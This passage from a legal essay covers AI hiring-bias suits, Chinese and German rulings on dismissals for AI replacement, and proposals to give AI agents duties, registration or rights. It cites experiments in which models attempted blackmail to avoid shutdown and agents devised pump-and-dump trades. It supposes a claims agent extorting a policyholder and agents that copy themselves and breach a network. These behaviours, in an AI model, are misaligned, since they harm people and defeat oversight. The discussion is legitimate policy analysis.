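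Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those based on disparate impact. Under that doctrine, a practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, even if nobody meant it to. If a tool passes 20% of applicants under 40 and 10% of older ones, the difference could support a claim even if no engineer programmed the tool to consider age. The doctrine suits AI well because a court does not have to decide whether a program had any intent.

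In May 2025, Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California gave preliminary permission for a collective action in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025). This allowed Mobley to notify other applicants with similar age claims and invite them to join, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* explains. In January 2026 Workday argued that federal age law protects only employees, not job applicants, from disparate impact. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts had held the same. Judge Lin still allowed the applicants' claims in an order of 6 March, which Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* says changed very little. In June she also kept the claims under California law, and in July she refused Workday an immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

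The current dispute is about whether the applicants can sue together. They asked for class status in September 2026, arguing that individual lawsuits would be unrealistically expensive and complex (Hoff 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). They mainly argue that Workday used the same screening design for all its customers, so a court can decide once whether that design discriminates (lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*). Workday replied in November that its tools were not used on all the applicants in the same way (Hoff 2026, *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit*).

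More than three years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether the tools discriminate. General law has been flexible enough to let the case proceed, but it has been much less effective at establishing what happened. In June 2026 the court ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, so the applicants cannot see it. Other cases may never reach the question of whether a tool discriminates. *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) describes two recent decisions which show that an employer can defeat a claim without a court deciding whether it used AI.

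### Dismissal law in China and Germany

Suing over a biased hiring tool doesn't help someone who has lost a job to AI. But existing law is very different in countries without at-will employment. Chinese tribunals have repeatedly used a general labour statute to rule for workers whose employers replaced them with AI.

Article 40(3) of China's Labour Contract Law lets an employer end a contract if a major change in "objective circumstances" has made it impossible to perform and the two sides cannot agree on new terms. An employer that wrongly relies on this ground owes double the statutory severance pay.

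The first widely reported case involved a man who had collected map data by hand since 2009. In early 2024 his company switched to automated collection and abolished his department, then dismissed him at the end of the year. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, reports that a Beijing arbitration committee ruled for him and that two courts agreed. To justify the dismissal, a change in circumstances had to be unforeseeable and outside the employer's control. Huanqiu's *员工因岗位被AI替代遭解雇 北京仲裁案例明确:构成违法解除* (2025) lists the committee's examples, including natural disasters and policy changes that force a company to move. This company had chosen to adopt AI to compete, so it could not pass the ordinary risk of new technology on to an employee. It also lacked adequate proof that it had tried to renegotiate his contract.

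The committee seems to have meant only that firms should expect technology to change, not that a firm hiring in 2009 could have foreseen the AI of 2024.

In Hangzhou, a worker identified as Zhou checked the output of AI models for 25,000 yuan a month until the models took over the checking. His employer offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan, a 40% cut, and dismissed him when he refused. According to EHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026), the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court held that the offer was unreasonable and that AI replacement was not a "major change" like a merger or relocation. The court also found no "business downsizing or operational difficulties", in a passage quoted by Michigan Public's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026). Zhou won more than 260,000 yuan, or about $38,000, according to Sixth Tone's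 *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000*.

A Guangzhou ruling that the court publicised in June 2026 suggests the limits of existing law. The court found that a company had unlawfully dismissed a graphic designer named Wei. The company had abolished his job because AI could do it, while creating new posts for designers who handle whole projects. Qianlong's *公司以“AI替岗”裁员，法官详解为何解雇违法* (2026) quotes the judge, Chen Shiyuan, as saying that courts cannot treat every AI replacement alike. They have to ask whether AI's takeover of that job in that industry was irresistible, unforeseeable and beyond the employer's reasonable control. The company clearly still needed designers, and it could not prove that it had offered Wei training or discussed another post with him. It had negotiated only over his exit pay. A future employer that keeps no such staff and can document its offers of retraining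 might have a stronger case.

Employers also have other ways to end employment. Taylor Wessing points out that Article 41 of the same law provides for redundancies after major technological innovation, and that an employer and worker can always end a contract by agreement.

These rulings won the three workers money but did not ban replacing people. Press reports can suggest otherwise. The Star's *Fired over AI, vindicated by court* (2026) says the courts held employers responsible for keeping such workers on the payroll. Wei had already received 41,000 yuan, and the court added 35,000, about $5,200, according to WWNO's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026). A company that saves a designer's salary every year can easily afford that once. Enforcement is another weakness. Eli Friedman, a labour scholar at Cornell whom WWNO interviewed, doubts that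 the Chinese state has the capacity or the interest to enforce its labour laws rigorously. The rulings may still change behaviour if more workers sue. In the New York Times article that The Star republished, Zhou's lawyer says people are now far more willing to sue, partly because the Hangzhou court designated Zhou's case as a model for others.

German law also requires more than US law. DW (2026) reports that an employer may dismiss someone for business reasons only if the job has permanently disappeared, the business decision is reasonable, and the person cannot continue in another post. If the insurer's 300 claims handlers worked in Frankfurt, automation could probably satisfy the first two conditions, but the insurer would have to consider the handlers for its other vacancies before dismissing anyone, which it would not have to do in Ohio.

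These differences support the case for waiting, because they show that a legislature can protect workers from AI without defining AI. But they also make waiting weaker advice for Americans, because US courts have no similar statute to extend.

### Why legislators might wait

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made the most influential argument that there is time to wait for evidence. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity, which transformed the economy, but slowly. They distinguish progress in AI models from the development of useful products, and both from diffusion, in which organisations adopt a technology and change how they work. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and production lines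 around electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to meet similar delays, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They want governments to gather evidence and make society more resilient to harm, but oppose drastic measures based on speculation about what AI might become.

If they are right, legislators can watch the first insurers automate, see who loses and write a better law than they could today. But this also depends on how quickly legislators act. Congress took 15 years to pass the WARN Act. If it spent three years collecting evidence on AI and another 15 passing a law, workers would get new protection after 18 years. Chubb expects to finish its cuts in three or four years. One slow bill doesn't show that Congress is always this slow, and it can move fast in an emergency, but waiting does little harm only if displacement is slower than legislation. Judging whether it is requires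 employment data, which are hard to interpret.

A second argument is that rules against automation penalise productivity. Suppose the insurer's 300 handlers cost $80,000 each, or $24 million a year, and settle 200,000 claims, at $120 a claim. If AI agents can settle them equally well for $20 each, the insurer saves $20 million a year, and competition may pass some of this on to policyholders as lower premiums. A law that delayed the change by a year would waste most of that money. Automating at once and giving every handler a full year's pay of, say, $60,000 would be far cheaper. The payments would total $18 million, leaving a surplus of $2 million in the first year.

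This is a good argument against making firms keep work that software does better, but a much weaker one for leaving the law as it is, because US law doesn't require the insurer to pay the $18 million. Economists often defend a change by arguing that the winners could compensate the losers, but the losers may reasonably care whether they will actually be compensated.

Lawmakers also risk writing rules for a technology that soon changes. In *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption*, Liu, Maas and colleagues discuss the first laws on deepfakes, realistic fake videos made with AI. In 2019 Virginia banned their use in non-consensual pornography, and bans in California and China followed within months. Critics found these laws narrow and full of loopholes. Liu and colleagues add that the focus on deepfakes missed cruder ways of faking video, and perhaps also fake text, which could be more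 useful for political propaganda. The concern about text has held up, since anyone can now generate it easily.

A law on "AI layoffs" could have the same problem. An employer might call its system ordinary software, or attribute the cuts to restructuring, as Zhou's employer did. The Chinese courts could disregard that label because their rule applied to any dismissal.

However, Liu and colleagues want legislators to create a general framework rather than wait. They compare reactive lawmaking to whack-a-mole and argue that a legal system that only reacts lets technology develop without guidance. Court cases can also build demand for a statute. In September 2026 China's highest court issued 24 articles of guidance on applying existing law to AI disputes, on the express premise that the country has no dedicated AI legislation, according to the National Law Review's *China's Supreme People's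 Court Issues First National Judicial Rules on AI Disputes*. But *Surge in AI-related court cases* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the growing number of cases has led to more calls for a comprehensive framework, and that the government was already working on legislation in May.

### The position of the US government

The Trump administration also opposes much new AI regulation, and has tried to stop the states from passing their own. In 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on state enforcement of many AI laws. It would have exempted general laws that treated AI like comparable technology, an exemption close to the principle of technology neutrality. The Senate removed the moratorium from the budget bill by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.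 An executive order cannot repeal a state's statute, so this strategy depends on judges striking down state laws or Congress overriding them.

Letting states try different rules is one of the better ways to get evidence about which rules work. Someone who wants to wait for evidence should therefore hesitate before blocking state laws, even though companies understandably object to following 50 sets of rules.

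Waiting also assumes that officials enforce existing law, but the federal government has weakened enforcement against hiring discrimination while holding back new law in this area. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against workplace discrimination, opposed Workday's attempt to dismiss Mobley's case and cited its own guidance on hiring software. Bloomberg Government reports that this guidance was later deleted, and that in April 2025 Trump ordered the agency and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. Private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still use the doctrine, but they have to find lawyers and pay for years of litigation.

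For the most powerful AI systems, the Trump administration has turned to voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. These measures might make an AI company more careful with its own models, but they would not affect an insurer that buys one of those models and closes its claims department.

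### Harm without a legal wrong

Every successful claim in these cases involved both a victim and a wrong. Air Canada gave a customer false information, and Zhou's employer dismissed him without a valid ground. Mobley has to show both that the screening kept him from getting work and that it was discriminatory. Displacement often harms many people without anyone having wronged them. When the invented insurer stops hiring, the graduates who would have become claims handlers lose opportunities, but the insurer has not deceived them, discriminated against them or broken a contract.

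The hiring freeze would raise few problems under Chinese or German dismissal law either, because the insurer dismisses nobody. Strict dismissal rules may even encourage a freeze, since a firm that expects to pay double severance for replacing a worker later has a reason not to hire one now. WWNO reports that nearly one in six Chinese people aged 16 to 24 could not find a job in June 2026. The rulings protect people like Zhou, who already had a job. Even he may struggle to find another, because he is 35 and many Chinese technology companies consider that too old.

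People who favour existing law can answer that markets are supposed to work this way. A bakery that loses its customers to a better one is harmed, but nobody thinks it should be able to sue. Societies deal with such losses through unemployment benefits, retraining and economic growth. On this view, the handlers' problem is a matter for social policy, and treating it as a legal wrong would expose the maker of any useful invention to lawsuits.

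That seems right about lawsuits. It is a less convincing reason to wait, because social policy also consists of statutes, and somebody has to decide when the existing ones are inadequate. They can't rely on lawsuits to find out, because a court learns about a hiring freeze only if someone has grounds to sue over it, and a layoff notice doesn't have to mention AI. Legislators who want to wait for evidence of displacement may therefore first have to pass a law that makes employers report it.

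## Giving AI agents duties, registration or rights

A displaced claims handler may have nobody to sue because nobody wronged him, and a policyholder could have a similar problem if the software that replaced him behaves badly. Suppose a manager at the insurer tells its AI claims agent to resolve disputes faster. The agent learns from a policyholder's medical records that she was once treated for alcoholism, and writes to her that her employer may hear about it unless she withdraws her claim. A human handler who sent that letter would have committed extortion, and a prosecutor could charge him and the policyholder could sue him. But the manager never thought of threats, and the insurer had tested the agent carefully before using it. Perhaps, then, no person is guilty of extortion, which requires intent, or liable for negligence, which requires carelessness, although the policyholder has suffered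 the same harm as if a human had sent the letter.

Some research makes this less far-fetched. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites research in which AI trading agents developed a pump-and-dump strategy (driving up a share's price to sell it to latecomers) without being asked. It also cites experiments in which models attempted blackmail to avoid shutdown.

Designing AI agents to obey the law might prevent some of this, but strictly speaking they have no legal duties. As O'Keefe (2025) points out in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, the law imposes duties on persons, and AI agents, like cows, are not persons.

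Intent may be the easier part of the problem. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an intention is largely a disposition to do what furthers a goal and avoid what frustrates it, and a system could have that without feeling anything. According to the report by O'Keefe and colleagues on the workshop on law-following AI, half the participants would judge human intent by looking for the person's actual mental state, and half by attributing whichever state best explains the behaviour. For AI, most chose some version of the second approach, though many still doubted that AI systems have mental states. Under the second approach, the purpose of the insurer's letter is obvious. But a finding that the agent intended extortion achieves little while the agent has no legal duties, no money and no identity that a court can recognise. Some scholars want to give agents one or more of these, and others would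 rather make a firm pay.

### Duties without rights

O'Keefe and his co-authors propose making AI agents legal actors. The law would attribute an agent's acts to the agent and impose duties on it, without giving it the general rights of a legal person. Lawyers are more used to the reverse, as with young children, who have many rights and few duties. A common objection is that an agent is a tool, and we blame the stabber for a stabbing, not the knife. O'Keefe and his co-authors reply that if a knife could perceive that its owner was about to commit murder, and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to.

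An important advantage of the proposal is that it would preserve legal duties that are otherwise lost when firms automate cognitive work. A human claims handler has his own duty not to threaten policyholders, separate from any duty of the insurer that employs him. That duty disappears when the insurer replaces him with software. Firms could therefore reduce their legal duties just by automating, which O'Keefe and his co-authors call manifestly unjust.

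Courts already deal with things that have duties but are not persons. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, notes that English admiralty law lets a claimant bring a case against a ship itself. In Spain, the community of owners in an apartment building is not a legal person, but it has a tax number, can hold its own assets and can be sued. Hernandez Delgado suggests that regulators could treat AI agents similarly. Each agent would have a separate fund, perhaps money set aside for its computing, from which a court could take fines or damages. If an agent repeatedly tried to break the law, a regulator could revoke its licence to use computing power.

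Critics worry that this would shield developers, because blaming the agent draws attention away from the people who built it. O'Keefe and his co-authors answer that recognising agents as actors clarifies the developers' role. Developers create and direct a new kind of actor, they argue, and should have to make sure it follows the law. Waltermann, a scholar at Maastricht University, likewise calls it a misconception that holding AI responsible would let others escape responsibility.

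I think the effect of making an agent liable depends on how a legislature writes the rule. Suppose the policyholder's loss is $50,000 and the agent's fund contains $10,000. If she can also collect from the insurer, the agent's liability helps her. If she can't, the insurer has paid $10,000 to avoid a $50,000 claim. Hernandez Delgado looks for models in which people connected with the entity have no automatic personal liability, which is the feature critics should fear. A statute could avoid most of the problem by stating that the agent's liability adds to the firm's and never replaces it.

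Other critics think the proposal gives agents too little. For a court to decide fairly whether an agent broke the law, the agent may need a lawyer, a right to appeal and access to legal defences. The workshop report acknowledges this, but predicts that agents would still need far fewer rights than most legal persons. Someone also has to speak for the agent at trial. The insurer would be a bad choice, though an obvious one, because it would often benefit from a finding that the agent alone was at fault.

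The history of duties without rights is also troubling. The main precedent is slavery, which O'Keefe and his co-authors mention for completeness and firmly reject as a model. They wonder whether a society could withhold rights from agents indefinitely once the agents became important to its economy.

### Which agent did it?

A court can't enforce a duty against an agent it can't find. Arbel and his co-authors illustrate this with a story set in 2030. A user accepts an offer from Anthropic's Claude to speed up a home internet connection. Claude makes 17 copies of itself, consults a service based on another company's model, and sends out several small, cheap Qwen models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the version of Claude recorded in the logs.

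Even counting the agents that took part is hard. If the law counts models, the original Claude, its 17 copies and every other Claude in the world are one agent, so a penalty would fall on many that had nothing to do with the break-in. If the law counts running copies, 18 agents took part, and the guilty one may no longer exist because it finished its task.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that a legal system might want to establish for AI agents. Thin identity links an AI system's act to a human who may be responsible, much as banks must know who their customers are. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has called for governments to register and identify AI agents. Thick identity distinguishes agents by their goals, so that a penalty reaches the one that misbehaved. Arbel and colleagues think both are necessary because human owners often can't prevent the harm. If a Walmart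 employee goes on a killing spree, Walmart may have had no way of knowing beforehand, while the employee knew his own plans and could have stopped.

Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Its founders would have to disclose who ultimately owns it. The government would issue it a digital key, and only acts carrying its certificate would legally count as the company's. An AI manager holding the key could give other agents narrower permissions. For example, an A-corp that handles insurance claims might let one agent approve payments of up to $5,000 but not write to policyholders.

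Thin identity follows from certification, since each certified act can be traced to a named owner. Thick identity is supposed to develop over time. Agents need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and an A-corp would hold both. Its manager would therefore share control only with agents that have similar goals, because one with different goals could waste or steal the assets. Badly organised A-corps would run out of money. A court could then treat whatever acts through a single key and budget as one agent, without needing a theory of machine identity.

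This is a clever way of avoiding a philosophical problem, and any liability rule will need some version of thin identity. I am less convinced that surviving A-corps would generally obey the law. Suppose an A-corp can earn $1 million from a fraud, has a 20% chance of getting caught, and would owe $3 million if caught. The expected penalty is $600,000, which is less than the gain, so a well-run A-corp whose only goal is to gain resources commits the fraud. It may be especially good at fraud because its agents cooperate so well. Registration makes penalties possible, but somebody still has to detect violations and set penalties large enough to deter them.

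Owners could also divide their business among many A-corps with few assets, and criminals could avoid registering. Arbel and his co-authors accept that voluntary registration would not be enough. Their *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) proposes mandatory registration in high-stakes fields such as finance and health care. They also expect customers to avoid unregistered agents, because those agents could not make enforceable contracts.

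### Companies run by software

Software may be able to get some legal standing without a new statute. Shawn Bayern, a law professor who wrote *Autonomous Organizations* (2021), has argued that US company law already allows this. A person sets up a limited liability company, signs an operating agreement that commits the company to doing whatever a certain program decides, and then withdraws as its only member. The company can still own property and make contracts, but no human is left in it. State laws often dissolve a company that stays without members for too long, and scholars disagree about whether the operating agreement can prevent this. A founder who remains a member avoids that problem and can still let software make nearly all the decisions. Ordinary corporations are less suitable because states such as Delaware require human directors.

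The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki wants to ban businesses run by algorithms, because he thinks they would be useful mostly for crime. He also worries that they would move to whichever jurisdiction regulated them least. Arbel and his co-authors reply that a country can make registration a condition of access to its markets and computing power. That seems plausible for the United States but much less so for a small country hoping to attract investment.

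Argentina is close to testing the idea. On 29 May 2026 President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to create "automated companies", which would operate through AI agents or other autonomous software and need no employees for ordinary operations, according to Ámbito's *Javier Milei impulsa proyecto para crear empresas sin trabajadores*. Milei called them "non-human corporations", which is misleading because each would need a human administrator, who would have to supervise the results of decisions made with AI, according to CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans*. The company would be liable for damage its AI systems caused. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, adds that the bill requires a human promoter with unlimited liability.

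The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. Arbel and his co-authors think his objection to this bill has some merit, but that registration would answer it. The bill requires an automated company to put "Automatizada" in its name but creates no registry of agents, no digital keys and no requirement to disclose the ultimate owners. So a victim may be unable to find out which company's agent caused the harm.

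In *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"*, Pessarini reported for the news agency EFE that the bill was still in committee in late September. The academic proposal behind it included insurance, supervisory bodies, a jointly liable human committee and an off switch, but a critic she interviewed said the bill does not specify these. Pablo Serdán, a lawyer, told her that even with named humans in charge, it would be hard to prove that they acted with intent or fault when algorithms made the decisions. The same gap appears in the extortion case, where an administrator who supervises thousands of decisions a day can truthfully say that he knew nothing about the letter.

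### Making a firm pay

The simplest way to help the policyholder is to make the insurer compensate her whether or not anyone there was careless. The doctrine of respondeat superior already makes an employer liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them well. *AI Entities as AI Agents* (Lior, 2020) applies the doctrine to AI by treating an AI system as an agent under the control of a human principal.

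The doctrine assumes that the employee committed a wrong, which an AI agent currently cannot do. A legislature could solve this by making agents legal actors, but it may not have to. According to the law firm Jones Walker, a paper by Gervais and Nay separates whether an entity is a legal person from who is responsible for its behaviour, and holds that attribution "can operate without status". A statute could say that a firm is liable for any act of its AI agent that would be a wrong if an employee did it. In private business, this would achieve most of what legal-actor status would, with fewer complications.

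Employers can escape liability when an employee acts for his own purposes. In 1995, a California court held that a hospital was not liable for a sexual assault by an employee because the assault was outside the scope of his job. This defence should usually be weaker for software than for people. The insurer might argue that extortion was outside the scope of its agent's task, but the agent had no private motive. It wrote the letter to carry out the insurer's instruction to settle a claim.

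Other scholars would adjust negligence law, which makes a firm pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. Negligence rules often give little protection against purely financial or emotional harm, and the policyholder has suffered both. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argues that courts should extend the duty of care to such harm when a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer. The policyholder would still have to prove that the developer or insurer was careless, which is difficult if that company tested the agent well.

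*Reasonable AI* (Diamantis, 2025) proposes the standard described earlier, which compares an AI system's injury rate with the combined rate for people and AI, regardless of what anyone knew or intended. Diamantis argues that this standard tightens as AI improves, provides a baseline even when few similar systems exist, and encourages firms to release "all and only" the systems that make people safer overall.

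The last claim is true only under certain conditions. Take a city where people and AI systems drive delivery vans.

| | Miles driven | Crashes per million miles | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 80 million | 4 | 320 |
| Existing AI | 20 million | 1 | 20 |
| Combined | 100 million | 3.4 | 340 |

A new AI system that has 3 crashes per million miles passes the test, because 3 is less than 3.4. If it takes over 10 million miles from human drivers, crashes fall from 340 to 330, as Diamantis would hope. But if a delivery firm uses it to replace 10 million miles of driving by the existing AI, perhaps because it is cheaper, crashes rise from 340 to 360, so a system can pass the test and still make the roads more dangerous.

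The test can also reject a system that would improve safety. Once AI drives 80 million of the 100 million miles, the combined rate is 1.6, and the new system fails even though it would prevent a crash for every million miles it took over from people. The test gives the right answer when a new system replaces a typical mixture of human and AI drivers, but firms choose which drivers to replace. Diamantis could reply that a rising standard pushes developers to build something better than 3, and that courts need a rule simple enough to apply. Both points are fair, but they support the test as a useful approximation, not as a guarantee of safety.

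The test also works much better for frequent accidents than for rare, serious misconduct. If handlers extort a policyholder once in every 500,000 claims and the agent does so once in 200,000, the agent is negligent. But an insurer that settles 200,000 claims a year would see only about one case a year, which could easily be chance.

Another proposal in the workshop report is to assess the AI system and its developer together. The more reasonably the system behaved, the less care the developer would legally owe. This would help a developer whose product made an understandable mistake, but would do little for the insurer's agent.

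Insurance will affect what any rule achieves. Suppose the agent commits a wrong in one claim in 20,000, and each wrong costs the insurer $50,000. That is 10 cases and $500,000 a year, or $2.50 a claim, compared with the $100 a claim that automation saved in the earlier example. Even strict liability would therefore hardly change the decision to replace the handlers, although it would compensate the victims and give the insurer a reason to improve its agent.

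The $2.50 would be easy to insure if the cases were independent, but they may not be. If 40 companies use the same model and an update makes it more aggressive, all of them could be sued in the same month, which is much harder to cover than misconduct by 40 separate employees. The workshop report says that insurers are beginning to sell policies specifically for AI, but that it is uncertain whether they can collect the data to design them well. *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) considers how the insurance available will affect judgments about how much liability is reasonable. If a rule created liability that no insurer would cover, victims might be left with a claim against a bankrupt company.

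### Rights to trade and own property

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose making humans safer by giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and bring basic lawsuits for harm. Their proposal concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work, and they assume that some of these systems will have goals that conflict with ours. The Institute for Law & AI notes in a summary of their argument that the law already gives such rights to corporations and nation-states.

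They analyse the conflict with game theory. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose peace is worth 3 to humans and 3 to the AI system. If one side attacks and the other is peaceful, the attacker gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1. Attacking is better whatever the other side does, because it yields 4 instead of 3 against a peaceful opponent and 1 instead of 0 against an attacker. Both sides therefore attack and get 1, although both would have preferred peace.

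Now suppose the two sides can trade for many years, which raises the value of peace to each by 5, to 8. Attacking a peaceful partner still yields only 4, because destroying the partner ends the trade. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so peace becomes possible but not certain. Salib and Goldstein themselves say that these rights are "not a panacea".

Trade requires legal rights because most of it depends on promises. An AI system that does a year of research for a later payment needs some assurance that people won't keep the research and delete the system. Courts can provide this by enforcing contracts. A bare promise not to harm AI systems, by contrast, creates no gains from trade. A forum summary of *Beyond control the strategic case for AI rights* describes the peace based on such a promise as fragile, because a small change in the balance of power could end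 it. Property also makes duties enforceable, since a system that owns property can lose it. Hernandez Delgado describes a more cautious version, drafted by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, in which human intermediaries would hold the enforceable contract and informally promise to pass the benefit on to the AI system.

The argument depends heavily on people having something to sell, so it is weakest in the future that displaced workers have most reason to fear, where AI can do nearly all human work better and more cheaply. Trading with people might then add 0.5 to the AI system's return from peace instead of 5. Peace would be worth 3.5 to it and attacking 4, so it again has reason to attack. The AI system may still pay people for some work because of comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at everything gains by specialising and buying the rest. If it spends computing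 power on one job, it can't use that power for another. But the principle doesn't guarantee that the pay will be enough to live on.

Giving AI systems rights could also speed up the transfer of economic power away from people. Suppose AI systems own 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 15% a year while people's wealth grows by 3%. After about 42 years, AI systems would own half of everything. This could happen without any theft, even if every trade benefited both sides. If AI systems had no property rights, the profits from the same work would belong to human owners, although perhaps very few of them.

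Salib and Goldstein could point out that people's wealth also more than triples in this example. In Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, they cite economists' estimates that AGI workers could speed up progress on the scale of a new Industrial Revolution, and argue that property and contract rights for AI would lay the groundwork for better economic outcomes. Someone who cares mainly about living standards might accept that trade-off, but it is much less attractive to those who worry about gradual disempowerment, because they think people need a large share of economic power to keep their political influence. I would want much better evidence that AI systems respond to contracts before giving them a right that would be hard to take back.

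### State bans on AI personhood

Idaho pre-emptively banned AI personhood in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine state legislatures that have introduced or enacted laws denying that AI can have legal personhood, consciousness or moral status. Oklahoma's House approved such a bill by 94 to 2 in March 2026. Tennessee's legislature sent a similar bill to the governor in April, according to AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026).

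SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that Cody Maynard, who sponsored the Oklahoma bill, said AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would". He was partly responding to stories of people trying to marry AI companions. The Regulatory Review calls such laws premature and too categorical, and says they settle the question permanently while research on AI cognition continues. They are not permanent, because a legislature can repeal its own statute. But a future court that found good reasons to recognise some limited status could not act on them until the legislature repealed the law.

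The bans may also do less than their supporters expect. Utah's forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, according to AGORA's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024). That would block Salib and Goldstein's proposal if the proposal required treating AI systems as persons. It is less clear whether it would block an A-corp, because the legal person is a company with human owners. Tennessee's bill excludes AI from the definition of "natural person", which means a human being and has never included companies. The bans might also allow legal-actor status, which O'Keefe and his co-authors designed to avoid personhood. An Ohio bill goes further and would deny AI legal rights as a spouse, manager or property owner, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition*. A ban on AI managers could affect a company run by software,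 depending on how courts interpreted "manager".

None of these bans would protect the 300 claims handlers. An employer may even prefer a tool with no rights, because such a tool has no legal claim to a share of the savings.

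## Reserving decisions for human beings

A human-decision rule is a law that requires a human being to make or review a certain decision. Several US states already forbid health plans to use AI to make clinical decisions without a clinician's involvement, according to National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* (2026). If the invented insurer sold health cover in one of these states, it would have to keep some people in its claims department, however cheap its software became.

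The insurer would need to keep many clinicians if the rule required them to read each patient's records and reach their own view, but very few if they only had to approve what the software proposes. Legislators are often vague about which they want, partly because people support these rules for different reasons.

### Why require a human?

The most common reason for reserving decisions for people is accuracy. HR Dive reported that Jerry McNerney, the California state senator behind two bills against automated firing, said in 2025 that hundreds of "bossware" products were on the market and that some had led to accidental terminations. A person who looked at the file might have caught the mistake. But accuracy justifies human review only as long as reviewers improve the results. Suppose an insurer's AI agents decide 400 claims a day and get 8 wrong. A reviewer who corrects 4 of those but wrongly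 reverses 10 of the other 392 leaves policyholders with 14 errors instead of 8. A rule based on accuracy should therefore depend on testing, and legislators should repeal it if the tests show that reviewers make the results worse.

When the insurer's agent threatened a policyholder on its own initiative, it was hard to hold anyone accountable because nobody at the company had intended the threat. A rule could name a person, perhaps the head of claims, who must answer for everything the agents do. She could answer for all 200,000 claims a year without deciding any herself, although it would be unfair to punish her for decisions she had no realistic way to control.

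Dignity concerns the person affected by the decision. Someone whose house has burned down may want another human being to hear what happened, even if the decision would be the same. That supports a right to a human on request, which the policyholder can give up because it exists for her benefit. Many would give it up, judging by the two-thirds of eligible Travelers customers who chose automated handling. California's AB 1609, signed in September 2026, is a small step toward such a right. According to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), companies with revenue above $500 million must genuinely try, during business hours, to connect a customer who asks for a person to one within 15 minutes, or else book an appointment. As the firm describes it, the law doesn't require that this person be able to decide the customer's claim.

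The last reason to reserve roles for people is to keep them in positions of influence. Employees who make decisions can refuse an order, warn a journalist or bargain for better treatment, and people lose that power when software makes most of a society's decisions. This reason applies even if the policyholder consents to a decision by software, because the rule protects everybody else.

Campaigners often combine keeping decisions in human hands with saving jobs. In a press release from National Nurses United (2026), the president of California's labour federation said a bill on AI in health care would ensure that AI tools "are controlled by humans and do not replace our jobs". But either aim can be met without the other. An insurer could dismiss 290 of its 300 claims handlers and leave the ten most senior in full control of its claims policy. It could also keep all 300 but have them approve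 whatever the software proposes, which would save their jobs without giving them much control.

These reasons can also conflict. If AI agents become clearly more accurate than reviewers, someone who cares about accuracy will want to remove the reviewers, while someone who cares about influence will want to keep them. A legislature that keeps them would be accepting some extra wrong refusals to keep human control. That might be reasonable, but the legislature should make the choice knowingly.

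### The European rules

The best-known rule reserving decisions for human beings is Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It binds public agencies as well as companies, so it can cover a benefits office or a bank.

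An organisation may automate such a decision under three exceptions: if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the result. A European insurer that relied on the contract exception could therefore let software refuse a claim, provided that a human reviewed the refusal if the policyholder objected. This comes close to the rule that dignity supports, but it only helps people who complain.

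The word "solely" creates an obvious loophole, because an organisation can add a human who approves everything. European data protection authorities have tried to close it with guidance saying that token human involvement doesn't count and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. An outsider can't easily tell whether a particular reviewer has either.

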